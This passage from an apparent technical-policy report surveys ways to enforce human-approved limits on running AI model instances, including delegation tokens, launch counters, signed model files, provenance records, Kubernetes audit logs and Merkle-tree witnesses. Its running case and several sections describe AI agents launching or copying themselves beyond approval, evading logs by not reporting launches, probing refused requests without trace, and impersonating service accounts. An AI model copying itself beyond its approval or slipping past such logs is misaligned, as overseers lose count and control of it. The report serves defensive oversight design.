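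Neither measure stops an instance that is already running. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that canceling a credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. If Haddad revoked her mandate one second after the agent sent a launch request, the instance could still start. An approval that ends on October 31 therefore needs a separate mechanism to shut instances down on that date.

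Delegation also creates a risk that authority will grow as programs pass it on. The usual remedy is narrowing, which means that no grant may be wider than the one before it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the common login standard, requires servers to check this at every step of the delegation chain. Mandato applies the rule to tools, conditions and dates. If a power needs human confirmation, an agent can't remove that requirement when it passes the power on.

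*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, dated June 15, 2026, proposes a format in which a token's holder can produce a narrower token without contacting the issuer. Any server with the original issuer's public key can check the whole chain offline. On the mailing list of the IETF's OAuth group, Neil (2026) objected that the wider parent token stays valid after an agent makes a narrower one, and asked what would prevent an agent further down the chain from presenting the parent token instead.

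### The 201st launch

Suppose that Haddad's permission is a simple signed token, and that the launch server checks only its signature, dates and contents. The agent presents it 200 times and gets 200 instances. The token states the limit, but it doesn't change when it is used, so the 201st request passes the same checks and the server starts another instance. As Schrock points out in a companion draft on budgets, enforcing the limit requires a shared record of past use.

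A simple counter can still allow too many launches. Suppose the limit is 200, 199 launches have taken place, and two servers receive requests at the same moment. Both read 199, approve a launch and write 200, so the counter shows 200 although 201 instances have started. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, so that the slower server finds nothing left.

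The company could instead issue 200 single-use tokens, each with its own serial number, and have the servers keep a list of the numbers they have accepted. A stolen token can then authorize at most one launch, and an inspector can match each launch to a serial number. All the servers must share that list, as they must share the random values in Schrock's receipts.

Single-use tokens also fail if the issuer replaces them too readily. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents from three model families through 282 high-risk actions in which the outcome was unclear, for example because a confirmation never arrived. In 4,036 of 10,152 runs (39.8%), the agents requested an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was missing. A system that tracked only used tokens always refused the old token but always issued a new one. An agent that received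 no confirmation of its 200th launch could get a token for a 201st this way without anyone acting dishonestly.

Xu and colleagues propose attaching the count to the human approval. Their system, CapLease, keeps one lasting record for each combination of action and confirmation, and repeated requests lead back to that record. It blocked all the repeats in the tests. An ordinary server ledger with the same records did equally well, so the gain came from the stored record, not the kind of token. Both systems also needed the receiving tool to recognize a retry of the same request. Otherwise, an agent could cause two launches while the ledger showed one.

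A limit is harder to enforce when several data centers share it. If the connection between them breaks, none can know whether another has used the last launch. Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that they can all keep launching safely only if each received its own share of the limit in advance, say 120 launches for East and 80 for West. The drawback is that West can't use East's spare launches until the connection returns.

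Zhu and Wang also consider a system that stops waiting for a reply and returns the unit to the budget. If the original action was only slow, the system has spent the same unit twice. The automatic restart in the case of the 203 instances went wrong in a similar way. Under their rule, the unit stays spent until there is reliable evidence that the action never happened and no longer can. With this rule for running instances, the company would have 199 for a while instead of 201. Zhu and Wang proved that their protocol stays within the budget, assuming every action passes through a trusted gateway, and tested it on a small scale with simulated crashes.

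### When a copy inherits its parent's token

A program's tokens often sit in its settings or memory, so copying the program can copy them too. If an AI agent holds a bearer token for 200 launches, and each server counts launches separately for each instance, the agent can start 200 copies of itself that each inherit the token. If every copy then starts 200 more, the second generation alone has 40,000 instances, all launched with a token that Haddad signed.

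Narrowing doesn't solve this because the rule allows a child's grant to equal its parent's, so every copy could hold a valid grant for 200 launches. Even if each child could launch only one instance, 200 children would add 200 instances and could pass the same grant to the next generation. As Zhu and Wang explain, two children can hold the same narrow permission when only one unit remains to spend.

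In CapLease, a child's budget is deducted from its parent's. If a parent with 200 launches gave 50 to a copy, it would have 150 left, and the total would stay at 200 however many copies existed. Mandato has quota counters, but Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation among six open design points. If an agent with a quota of 200 issued two narrower mandates, each also with a quota of 200, it is unresolved whether they could use 400 launches between them.

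A shared counter limits the number of copies but does not show which copy made each launch. Mandato identifies an agent by its key, deployment fingerprint and model version. An exact copy would have the same model version and perhaps the same fingerprint. If it also had the parent's key, the log would attribute its launches to the parent. To tell the two apart, the launch system has to give every new instance its own key and withhold the parent's key.

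### Proving that a launch met a policy

A company that rents machines to an AI developer might want proof that a launch met the developer's approval policy, while the developer might not want to reveal the details. A zero-knowledge proof can satisfy both companies because it convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) apply this method to AI agents in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, first released in July 2026 and published in *Frontiers in Computer Science* in September. They hypothesize that a single proof can tie together the agent, the exact request, the circumstances and the policy while keeping private details hidden.

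In the prototype, the agent keeps its secret key, attributes and plan of action private. It sends the gateway a hash that identifies it, a hash of the plan, a one-time number, the time and a proof that the hidden values satisfy the policy. The gateway checks the proof and looks up the one-time number in a list of those already used. Together, the conditions amount to 531 arithmetic constraints.

On a desktop processor, averaged over 20 runs, the agent took about 62 milliseconds to prepare the values and 352 milliseconds to produce the proof. Checking the proof took 309 milliseconds. These times include starting the software for each step. The proof was 805 bytes. The delay would hardly matter in a launch that involves loading a 200-gigabyte file. A more complicated policy would take longer to prove.

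The prototype covers only part of the hypothesis. It ties the proof to the agent and the plan, but not to the circumstances of the request, and the public data don't identify the version of the policy. The researchers have not tested it on a delegation chain, and nobody has independently audited it. It also needs a one-time setup that outsiders must trust, because anyone who kept the secret values from that setup could produce false proofs.

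The method itself has other limits. The proof doesn't prevent reuse, so the gateway keeps a list of used numbers, which serves the same purpose as the launch counter. The proof also doesn't show what happened afterwards, so a company could prove that a plan for 200 instances met its policy and then run 203. Gabbay (2026) proposes similar proofs in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* and adds that they can't show that the policy itself is right.

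Secrecy could also conflict with a rule on copies, because an inspector needs the approver's name. The company could put Haddad's name in the plan and keep it hidden from the firm that rents out the machines. If an inspector later asked, the company would hand over the plan, and the inspector would check it against the hash the gateway had received.

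## Signed model files and the identity of running copies: OpenSSF Model Signing

An approval receipt or launch token identifies a model by its hash, and someone has to compare that hash with the files a machine is about to load. Developers can help outsiders do this by signing their models. Several large companies back a common signing format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group for open-source software security. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, describes the format.

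### From model files to a signature

A released model usually consists of many files. Suppose that the company in the case of the 203 instances splits its 200 gigabytes of weights into 40 files and adds a settings file and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model processes. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, explains how a developer would sign all 42 files together:

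1. The signing program hashes each file. It can work on several files at once and split very large ones into portions.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest, puts the manifest into a standard form and can compute one root hash that stands for the whole model.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a small separate file, so the model files don't change.
4. Before loading the model, the recipient checks the signature, decides whether to trust the signer, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch fails the check.

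Ruth Haddad's receipt contained the hash of one weight file. A receipt for this model would contain the root hash instead. The root hash also covers the settings, so a copy with the same weights but edited settings would not be the approved model.

A company can sign its model files with a long-lived key or through Sigstore, a service that gives the signer a short-lived certificate after an online login, so there is no permanent key to steal. The certificate names an account, which may belong to an automated release system instead of a person.

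CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the files before publication. For a similar reason, it recommends checking the signature just before loading the weights.

### Who signs and who checks

The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed each version of the models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. CoSAI calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signed models. Google (2025) announced version 1.0 of the signing software that April, with plans to build it into the upload process of other hubs.

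*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed edits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) on Hugging Face, the main hub for open-weight models. The count is only a rough guide to current practice because it predates OMS and covers signed changes to a repository, not signed models.

Signatures are useful only if someone checks them, and few operators do so automatically. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes. Kubernetes can refuse to start a program whose signature is invalid. But KServe usually downloads the model after that decision, from a storage address whose contents can change, and operators have to set up any check of the model's signature by hand. Many developers write working code that loads a model without verifying its identity or integrity,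 a pattern that *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls "provenance-blind integration".

Kliukovkin proposes putting the signature check in the component that downloads the model. In the strict mode, an instance doesn't start if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashes. Hashing the model adds little time if it's done during the download. For a 140-gigabyte test file, the download alone took 37 minutes, and hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. Hashing afterwards added about 20 minutes.

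The proposal doesn't check the model files every time an instance starts, which matters for a rule on copies. If only the main program crashes, Kubernetes restarts it without repeating the download step, so the restarted instance loads whatever is on the disk.

### One signature fits every copy

A basic OMS signature supports the claim that, according to a named signer, a model has a certain hash. The claim holds for every exact copy, wherever it runs and whoever started it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly and irreversibly open-weight models spread. At the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month, and every unaltered download has the same hashes.

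In the case of the 203 instances, all but the compressed copy would pass a signature check.

Kliukovkin points out that a signature verifies "provenance, not intent". If a launch service accepts anything the company's release team has signed, someone who controls the storage can substitute an older or different model whose signature is also valid. Kliukovkin's design therefore also checks the model's name and, where available, its version. A launch service that enforces approvals can be stricter by comparing the root hash with the one in the approval. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) argues more generally that signed provenance should not automatically count as proof of human authority.

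Recording the approval with each launch makes more sense than putting it in the signature file, because a company signs a model once and may launch it many times under different approvals. OMS does reserve a section of the signature file for custom fields, which could hold an approval, though Maruseac and colleagues listed support for that section as still to come.

### A record for each instance

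The launch service could write a signed record whenever it starts an instance. In this invented example, it refers to Haddad's receipt:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identity | East-143, with its own public key |
| Model | Hash 7be41c09 |
| Approval | Receipt with shared random value 91f3be27 |
| Launch number under this approval | 143 |
| Host | Machine 17, East data center |
| Start time | October 1, 2026, 09:41:07 |
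| Requested by | Release tool |
| Parent instance | None |
| Replaces | None |
| Signature | Launch service of the East data center |

The model's hash ties the record to the signed files, the random value ties it to the approval, and the launch service's signature protects both links. To check that a running instance is the one the record describes, an inspector sends it a fresh random number. The instance signs the number with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key in the record. The private key should stay in a hardware chip, so that a copy of the instance can't answer in its place.

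The launch numbers help show whether the records are complete. If they run from 1 to 260 and number 178 is missing, the company has to explain the gap. But deleting the most recent record leaves no gap, and an instance that bypassed the launch service never had a number.

The record would also help with the accidental replacement. If it listed the new instance as a replacement for East-88, and East-88 was still responding, the inspector would know which two instances to ask about and the company would know which one to stop.

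The parent field records which instance, if any, launched the new one. If the AI agent ran on East-61 and asked for another instance, the new record would name East-61 as the parent, which would be strong evidence that an AI system had copied itself. The field is reliable only if agents must sign launch requests with their own instance's key and can't use an engineer's credential.

All of this depends on the launch service reporting accurately. Confirming that an instance loaded the listed file requires a hardware-signed report of what the machine has loaded.

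### Atlas and SLAI T-Rex

A hash doesn't show how a model was made. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that nobody can repeat a training run and get exactly the same weights, so an outsider can't confirm a model's history by recreating it. Someone has to record the history as it happens.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a method, developed at Intel Labs, for tracing a finished model back to its original data. Software alongside the training system hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage, such as datasets and weights. At the end of the stage, it writes a record of what happened and signs it with a key generated in protected hardware. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a checker can follow the links backwards from the model. An append-only log stores the records, and a verification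 service checks the signatures, the hashes and the recorded operations.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning two small models (training them further on new data), the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training slowed by less than 8%. The tests were preliminary, and the researchers note that current hardware protection is harder to extend to graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models.

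If the company fine-tuned the model that Haddad approved, Atlas could prove that the new version descends from 7be41c09. The inspector would still have to read the approval to decide whether it covered descendants. Atlas records files and the operations that produced them, so 200 instances of one model would share a single history, and that history would not show that a person had approved launching them.

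A simpler system comes closer to identifying the running model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes how engineers trained versions of the DeepSeek-V4 models to solve planning and scheduling problems. They wanted to trace every test score back to the exact weights that produced it. Their process has two training stages, followed by conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment and evaluation. Each stage writes a manifest when it finishes. One copy goes to a central registry and the other stays with the output, for example in the weights folder.

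Different versions of a model can run under the same name, so the engineers don't rely on a server's address or displayed model name to identify a model. When they deploy one, the launch procedure reads the manifest in the weight folder and writes a deployment manifest that lists an identifier for the deployment, the weights and training run it came from, the path to the weights and the server's address.

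Keeping two copies of each manifest helps an inspector, because the copy beside the weights remains available if the registry is down or wiped, and a difference between the two suggests that someone edited one of them. But anyone who can write to both places can change both, and the manifests as described include no hash, signature or approver. They also wouldn't show how many instances were running, since one deployment may consist of many instances behind one address.

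The registry labels each link by how firmly it is established, which would be useful in court. The strongest label means that the later stage read the earlier stage's manifest directly. A weaker one means that two records name the same folder, whose contents could have changed in the meantime. Engineers can also register training runs after the fact. This is reasonable for research, but a rule requiring approval before copying would need to separate these late entries from records written at launch.

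### Compressed copies

A compressed or fine-tuned model no longer matches its original signature, so CoSAI recommends that whoever made the changes sign the new version, ideally with a link to the old signature. A person making an unapproved copy has no reason to sign it. The OMS signature is a separate file, and the model still runs if someone deletes it.

Even an honest signature on a compressed model file proves only who released it, not that the file is a faithful version of the original. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) investigated whether outsiders could check a file's faithfulness by repeating the compression. Of the 198 repositories they examined, drawn from the most-downloaded on Hugging Face in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, none recorded the build of the compression software in enough detail for an outsider to recreate it.

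For many formats, compression software searches for the best scale for each small block of weights, and a tiny rounding difference can change which scale it picks. Liu and Tsai compressed the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux machine with default settings, and the files differed in three of four formats. They differed because one machine multiplied and added in a single step, while the other rounded between the two. After Liu and Tsai switched off the single-step method, the files matched in all four formats.

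They then tried to recreate eight published files, two compressed versions from each of four repositories. Using only what the publishers disclosed, they reproduced one. When they also supplied the rounding setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor.

An inspector could use this method on the compressed copy from the rented machine. The inspector would read the precision of each part from the file, then compress the company's original to the same precisions under several likely settings. An exact match would show that the copy came from the company's model.

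A failed match would prove little, because whoever made the copy may have used a calibration file, which the software uses to identify the weights that matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate one such file from the same text and got slightly different numbers. Compressing with their version changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. The other 194 were identical, far more than two unrelated models would probably share. So a partial match could also be evidence of a common origin. But if the company built its model on someone else's open-weight model, the match might come from that shared base.

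### Watermarks and ancestry tests

Fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a model, leaving few identical parts to compare. Developers can prepare for this by planting a watermark, either a pattern in the weights or an unusual behavior, such as a fixed answer to a secret question. Deleting the metadata doesn't remove the watermark. A developer could put a different watermark in each stored copy, but each copy would then have its own hash, and the approval would have to list every hash. Instances that loaded the same stored copy would still share a watermark.

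According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), making these marks survive changes to the model is an open problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that people can remove, forge or degrade the marks on AI-generated content with fairly simple processing. If weight marks were as easy to forge, someone could make another company's model look like a copy of Haddad's.

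Ancestry tests compare two models to estimate whether one descends from the other, and they need no mark. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) proposes such a test for fine-tuned models, in which a trusted authority examines weights and test data submitted by whoever claims the relationship. This suits a developer trying to prove that a stolen model is its own. A developer accused of making an unapproved copy would not want to prove the link, so a regulator would need the power to demand the original weights.

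No single error rate applies to these methods, because accuracy depends on the test, the model and how heavily someone has altered the copy. A court would need the rate for the particular test and kind of alteration. False matches matter especially in a broad search. If a test wrongly linked 1% of unrelated models to the company's, checking 5,000 unrelated models would produce about 50 false matches.

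Rounding differences also make tampering harder to detect. In Liu and Tsai's tests, scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of a compressed model's weights could pass as ordinary variation between computers, and their statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted change.

Even a perfect ancestry test would show only that the rented machine held a descendant of the company's model. It couldn't distinguish a stolen copy from one an engineer had made with permission but failed to register.

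### Registered owners instead of counted copies

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law should not base accountability on individual copies. Their example is a household AI agent that starts 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult other companies' AI systems, and one of the AIs involved uses default passwords to get onto a defense contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorized the connection. The original agent and its copies could count as one actor, since they began identical, or as 18, since each had its own task and memory.

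Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity connects each act of an AI to a responsible human, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties fall on the AI that caused the harm and give it a reason to behave differently. They reject the model and the instance as reliable units because instances may share one goal or work against each other.

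Their solution to both is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. The law would attribute an act to the A-corp only if it carried the certificate, which could be traced to the owner no matter how many copies had used it. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from competition. AIs need money and computing power, so a manager would share control only with AIs that had its goals, and A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources.

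Under the proposal, the old and new copies in the case of the 203 instances would all act under the company's certificate, so a court could hold the company responsible for the accidental replacement without deciding which instances were surplus. An inspector enforcing the limit of 200 would still need to count the instances, and could not use the certificate to tell them apart because it would be the same on all of them.

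The instance that the AI agent launched is a harder case. After the owner handed over the certificate, an AI manager could give another AI permission to start copies with no human involved. The launch would be a valid act of the A-corp but could still break the Beijing rule. A legislature could require a human owner to sign every launch approval, but that would reduce the independence that distinguishes an A-corp from an ordinary company.

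The compressed copy has no certificate, so the law would not treat its acts as the company's. If rental firms had to ask for a certificate, the inspector could find out whether the company had rented the machine or someone else had used its name. This check would help only if the person or AI behind a copy had to rent a computer. A copy on a hacked machine, like the copies that language models made in the Palisade Research tests, needs no rental contract or certificate.

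## Approval checks and audit logs at launch: Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Few operators check a model's signature automatically, but Google runs a similar check on its own software before launch. Its services run on Borg, an internal orchestration system similar to Kubernetes. Borg handles hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the check, known as BAB. Google built it to reduce insider risk, the danger that one employee, or an attacker using that employee's account, could access users' data without anyone else's approval. A launch service that enforced approvals for AI copies would work in much the same way, though BAB wasn't designed to count them.

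### From reviewed code to a running job

A typical change to a Google service goes through five steps:

1. An engineer writes the change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it. The owners of the system must approve it too.
2. A build system, isolated from the employees who use it, turns the code into a program. It signs a record that lists the source code, the other components, the build settings and the hashes of the resulting files.
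3. An employee or an automated tool asks Borg to start the program under the service's identity. Only the employees responsible for running a service may do this.
4. Borg's central controller asks BAB whether the job meets the service's policy. By default, the program must be traceable to its source code, and both the code and the launch settings must come from the reviewed repository.
5. If the job passes, the controller gives it a certificate, which the job uses to prove its identity to other services, and starts it. If it fails, Borg refuses to start it, even if the person asking has permission to launch.

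The policy is code, so an engineer can't loosen it without a review. At least once a day, BAB checks the jobs that Borg has started against the latest policies. If a job no longer complies, BAB notifies the service's owners and leaves the fix to them.

In an emergency, a developer can override the check by setting a flag and typing a justification, and Borg then starts the job. BAB logs the job's details, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code, and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service. The override also keeps Google running if BAB fails. Under a rule that requires approval before copying, the log entry would be good evidence that a launch skipped the normal check, but a regulator would still have to decide whether one developer's typed justification counted as approval.

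Services without access to sensitive data can have a looser policy or turn BAB off. Google also exempts some work from human review before launch, notably the repeated small changes engineers make while developing machine learning code. It uses "alternative controls" for the exempted work but doesn't describe them. This exemption matters for a rule on AI copies because researchers may start many instances of unreleased models during development.

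Google Cloud sells a related product to other companies. In one version it describes, each stage of a release, such as the build or a security scan, adds a signed statement, and the system blocks a deployment if a required statement is missing. A company could require an approver's signature as one of these statements.

### Which human acts leave a record

Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) can link a running job to the engineer who wrote the code and the one who reviewed it, and Google keeps the source code for at least 18 months. Policy changes go through the same review, and the developer's justification for an emergency launch is recorded. These people made decisions about the software, but may not have decided how many copies should run. If the reviewed settings include the number of copies, the reviewer approved that number too.

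Nobody approves later automatic steps, such as Borg restarting a failed machine's work elsewhere or a scaling tool adding copies to meet higher demand. The software is the same and still meets the policy. Its signed build record can be traced to the code's author and reviewer, who may have finished their work months earlier.

BAB would therefore have caught little in the case of the 203 instances. The accidental replacement ran approved software. The AI agent with a valid credential launched the approved program unchanged, though it would have failed the check if it had tried to launch altered code. The compressed copy ran on a rented machine that Borg didn't control.

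BAB checks code and configuration, so its build record covers model weights only if engineers pack them into the program's container (the bundle of files that Borg starts). If the program downloads the weights after BAB's check, there is the same gap as with KServe.

### One entry in a Kubernetes audit log

A company that uses Kubernetes can get a record of launches from the Kubernetes audit log. People and programs control Kubernetes by sending requests to a central program, the API server, which can log each one. Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists the questions the log should help administrators answer, including what happened, when, and who initiated it.

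Suppose the company with 200 approved instances runs them on Kubernetes. On October 1, its release tool places the order that Ruth Haddad approved. Eight days later, a machine fails and Kubernetes replaces the lost instance. The table shows invented values for some fields listed in Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*.

| Field | Entry for the order | Entry for the replacement |
|---|---|---|
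| User | Service account "release-tool" | Service account "replicaset-controller" |
| Action | Create | Create |
| Object | Deployment "support-model" | Pod in the group "support-model" |
| Sender's address | 10.0.4.17 | 10.0.0.2 |
| Time received | October 1, 2026, 09:02:05 | October 9, 2026, 03:12:44 |
| Content of the request | 200 copies; weight file hash 7be41c09 | One copy; weight file hash 7be41c09 |
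| Result | Success | Success |

A deployment is the Kubernetes form of a deployment order. A pod is one or more programs that run together, and here each pod is one instance.

Haddad's name is not in either entry. The release tool placed the order using a service account, which Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* defines as a "non-human account" that gives a program its own identity. Built-in programs called controllers then created the pods. iximiuz Labs' *Tutorial on Kubernetes* explains that one controller turns the deployment into a replica set, which specifies how many pods there should be, and another creates or deletes pods to match that number. If the company replaces 60 instances in a month, the second controller's account appears on all 260 pod creations. Another controller, the autoscaler, can change the number ordered, so the figure of 200 may not come from a person either.

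The account in a log entry can also be misleading. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, all the controllers share one credential unless the operator sets an option that gives each its own. STIG Viewer's *The Kubernetes Controller Manager must create unique service accounts* (2026), a page of U.S. military security rules, rates the shared credential as a high risk. With a shared credential, the log would show the same account for the autoscaler's changes and for the replacement of crashed instances.

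Kubernetes also has a standard "edit" role, whose holders can run programs under any service account in their part of the system. An AI agent with an engineer's edit role could start a program under the release tool's account and use it to order more instances. The log would record the order as coming from the release tool.

The company could add the missing link to Haddad. Software that checks requests as they arrive can attach short notes to their log entries, so a checker that verified Haddad's receipt could add the receipt's random value, 91f3be27. Each pod's description identifies its replica set. If the log holds the full content of each request, an inspector could trace a replacement pod back to its replica set, the deployment, the order and finally the receipt.

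### What default settings lose

Kubernetes logs no requests until the operator supplies a policy file. The policy sets one of four logging levels for each kind of request: nothing, basic facts, basic facts and the request's content, or basic facts and the content of both the request and the response. At the basic level, the entry for October 1 would show that the release tool created a deployment, but not that it asked for 200 copies.

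Companies that rent Kubernetes from a cloud provider get the provider's default logging settings. Amazon's service sends audit logs only to customers who turn them on, and AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs* describes delivery as "best effort". Google's service records the creation of pods in full. But when a program crashes and restarts inside its existing pod, the audit log can show only an update to the pod's status. According to Google Cloud's *Audit policy*, status updates go to a separate log whose contents depend on the customer's settings.

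A busy system can also lose log entries. By default, when Kubernetes sends its log to an outside service, it sends an average of at most 10 batches a second of up to 400 entries each, or 4,000 entries a second, and holds up to 10,000 more in a buffer. If 5,000 entries arrived every second, the buffer would fill in about ten seconds and Kubernetes would start dropping entries. It counts the entries it drops, so an inspector could ask for that number.

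Deleting logs too soon can erase the most important entry. Tenable's *Ensure that the --audit-log-maxage argument is set to 30 or as appropriate* recommends keeping logs for at least 30 days. If the company kept them for exactly 30, an inspector who arrived on November 15 would find nothing from before October 16. The log would still contain some replacements, but not the order for the 200 instances that explains them.

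### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Kubernetes can write its audit log to an ordinary file, which an administrator could edit. A hash chain like Mandato's would reveal the edit, but chains are slow to check. To confirm that the first of a million entries belongs to the chain, an inspector who has only the latest hash needs a hash for every later entry, about 32 megabytes.

A Merkle tree needs far less data. For a log of eight launches, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. Any change to an entry changes the root.

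The company can use an inclusion proof to prove that launch 3 is in the log. It gives the inspector the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The inspector hashes entry 3, then joins the result with each of the three hashes in turn, hashing again after each join. If the final value equals the root the inspector already has, the entry is in the log.

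Each extra hash in a proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so the proof for a log with n entries needs about log2(n) hashes, rounded up. At 32 bytes per hash, a proof takes 8 hashes (256 bytes) for a log of 200 launches and 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a log of a million entries.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose an inspector recorded the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The company supplies the combined hashes of entries 1 to 4, of 5 and 6, and of 7 and 8. The inspector hashes the first two together to recompute the old root, then uses all three to compute the new one. If the company had deleted or altered any of the first six entries, it could not produce hashes that give both roots.

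### Outside witnesses

Both proofs depend on the root, which the company running the log computes. A dishonest company could keep two logs, one with 200 launches for the regulator and another with 203 for itself. Inclusion proofs from either log would pass, because each log would have its own root.

Two outsiders can catch this by comparing the roots they received. Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History* that the method requires at least two independent checkers, and that a log on a single machine with a single user has only one. The user would have to publish the roots regularly or deposit them with a third party.

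A regulator could make such comparisons routine by appointing a witness, an outside organization that stores the last root it saw. Each time the company sends a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof passes. Inspectors then accept only roots the witness has signed. The witness needs only the roots and proofs, so the company can keep the launches themselves confidential. Public logs, such as Apple's log of the server software for its AI service, work on a similar principle and let anyone monitor them.

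### The "Right to History" prototype

Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, checkable record of what AI agents do on their computers, and built a prototype called PunkGo to provide one. An agent submits each action to a central program, the kernel, which checks whether the agent has permission, records the action in a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. A user can mark certain actions as needing approval. For these, the kernel records the request, waits for a human to approve or reject it, and records the outcome.

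One of its rules is similar to the Beijing rule. Only human users can create agents, each new agent must have a declared creator and purpose, and the kernel blocks agents from creating other agents.

Zhang tested the prototype on a desktop computer:

- Recording an action that changed something took about 1.3 milliseconds at the median, and the kernel could record roughly 400 actions a second. At that rate, it could log 200 launches in half a second.
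- Approving a held action took about 3 milliseconds in total, without counting the time a person takes to decide. This figure comes from only eight trials.
- With 10,000 entries in the log, an inclusion proof took up 448 bytes and 19 milliseconds to produce. Zhang tried to test 100,000 entries but gave up, because the software reloads every stored hash each time it adds an entry.
- Zhang altered the third of five entries directly in the database, and the proof for that entry then failed.

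The prototype doesn't log refused requests, which weakens it as evidence. An agent could try many times to create another agent without leaving a trace. These attempts also appear to use none of the agent's energy budget, a limited quota that its actions use up, because the kernel rejects a forbidden request before it reserves any energy. That would weaken Zhang's argument that the budget discourages such probing. Zhang notes that the software could log refusals too, and a regulator would want it to.

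The larger gap is that the kernel records actions but doesn't carry them out. An agent runs a program itself and then reports the result, and the kernel checks the format of the report but not whether it is true. An agent that started a copy of itself and never reported it would leave no entry. A user with full control of the computer could also stop the kernel and rebuild the whole tree, and only someone with an earlier root could detect the change.

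### Launches that nobody logged

Every append-only log has Zhang's gap. The log's proofs cover only the entries it holds, so both kinds of proof would still verify if the log listed 200 launches while 203 instances were running.

One remedy is to make the log entry a condition of launch. The launch service would write the entry, wait for a witness to sign a root that includes it, and only then give the new instance its certificate. Kubernetes has a simpler version, a strict mode in which the API server refuses a request if it can't log the request's arrival. But the sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation doesn't log arrivals, so an operator who copied it would probably disable the protection without noticing.

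Operators may object that a fault in the log would then stop all launches, including replacements for crashed instances. With 60 crashes a month among 200 instances, a 12-hour fault would leave only about one instance unreplaced. The harm would be much greater if a power failure took down the whole data center while the log was out of service. An override like Google's would let the company restart its service and leave a list of launches for someone to review afterwards.

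The condition works only when an instance needs something from the launch service, as a Borg job needs its certificate to use other Google services. It would not have stopped the compressed copy on the rented machine.

A second remedy is to compare the log with the computing power in use. Suppose each approved instance uses eight graphics processors, and the log accounts for 1,600 processors, but the data center's power and scheduling records show 1,608 in use. The extra eight could be running one unlogged instance. An inspector would have to rule out other jobs, so the company would have to account for everything running on its machines, including training runs and tests.

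This method can easily miss small copies. A version compressed to a quarter of its size might fit on two processors, about 0.1% of the total, and the usual variation in power use could hide it. For copies on rented machines, the inspector would need the rental firm's records. For single computers, Zhang suggests a finer check that compares what an agent reports with a trace of its programs' requests to the operating system, but describes matching the two as an unsolved research problem.

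### Two-person approval for access to weights

Google's code review requires two people to agree on a software change. AI developers now describe a similar requirement for access to model weights, which would make it harder for one employee to take a copy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code of practice. Its controls on unreleased weights include "multi-party approval" and "detailed logging," along with encryption and continuous monitoring. The framework doesn't specify how many people must approve access, what they see before they approve, or how long OpenAI keeps the logs.

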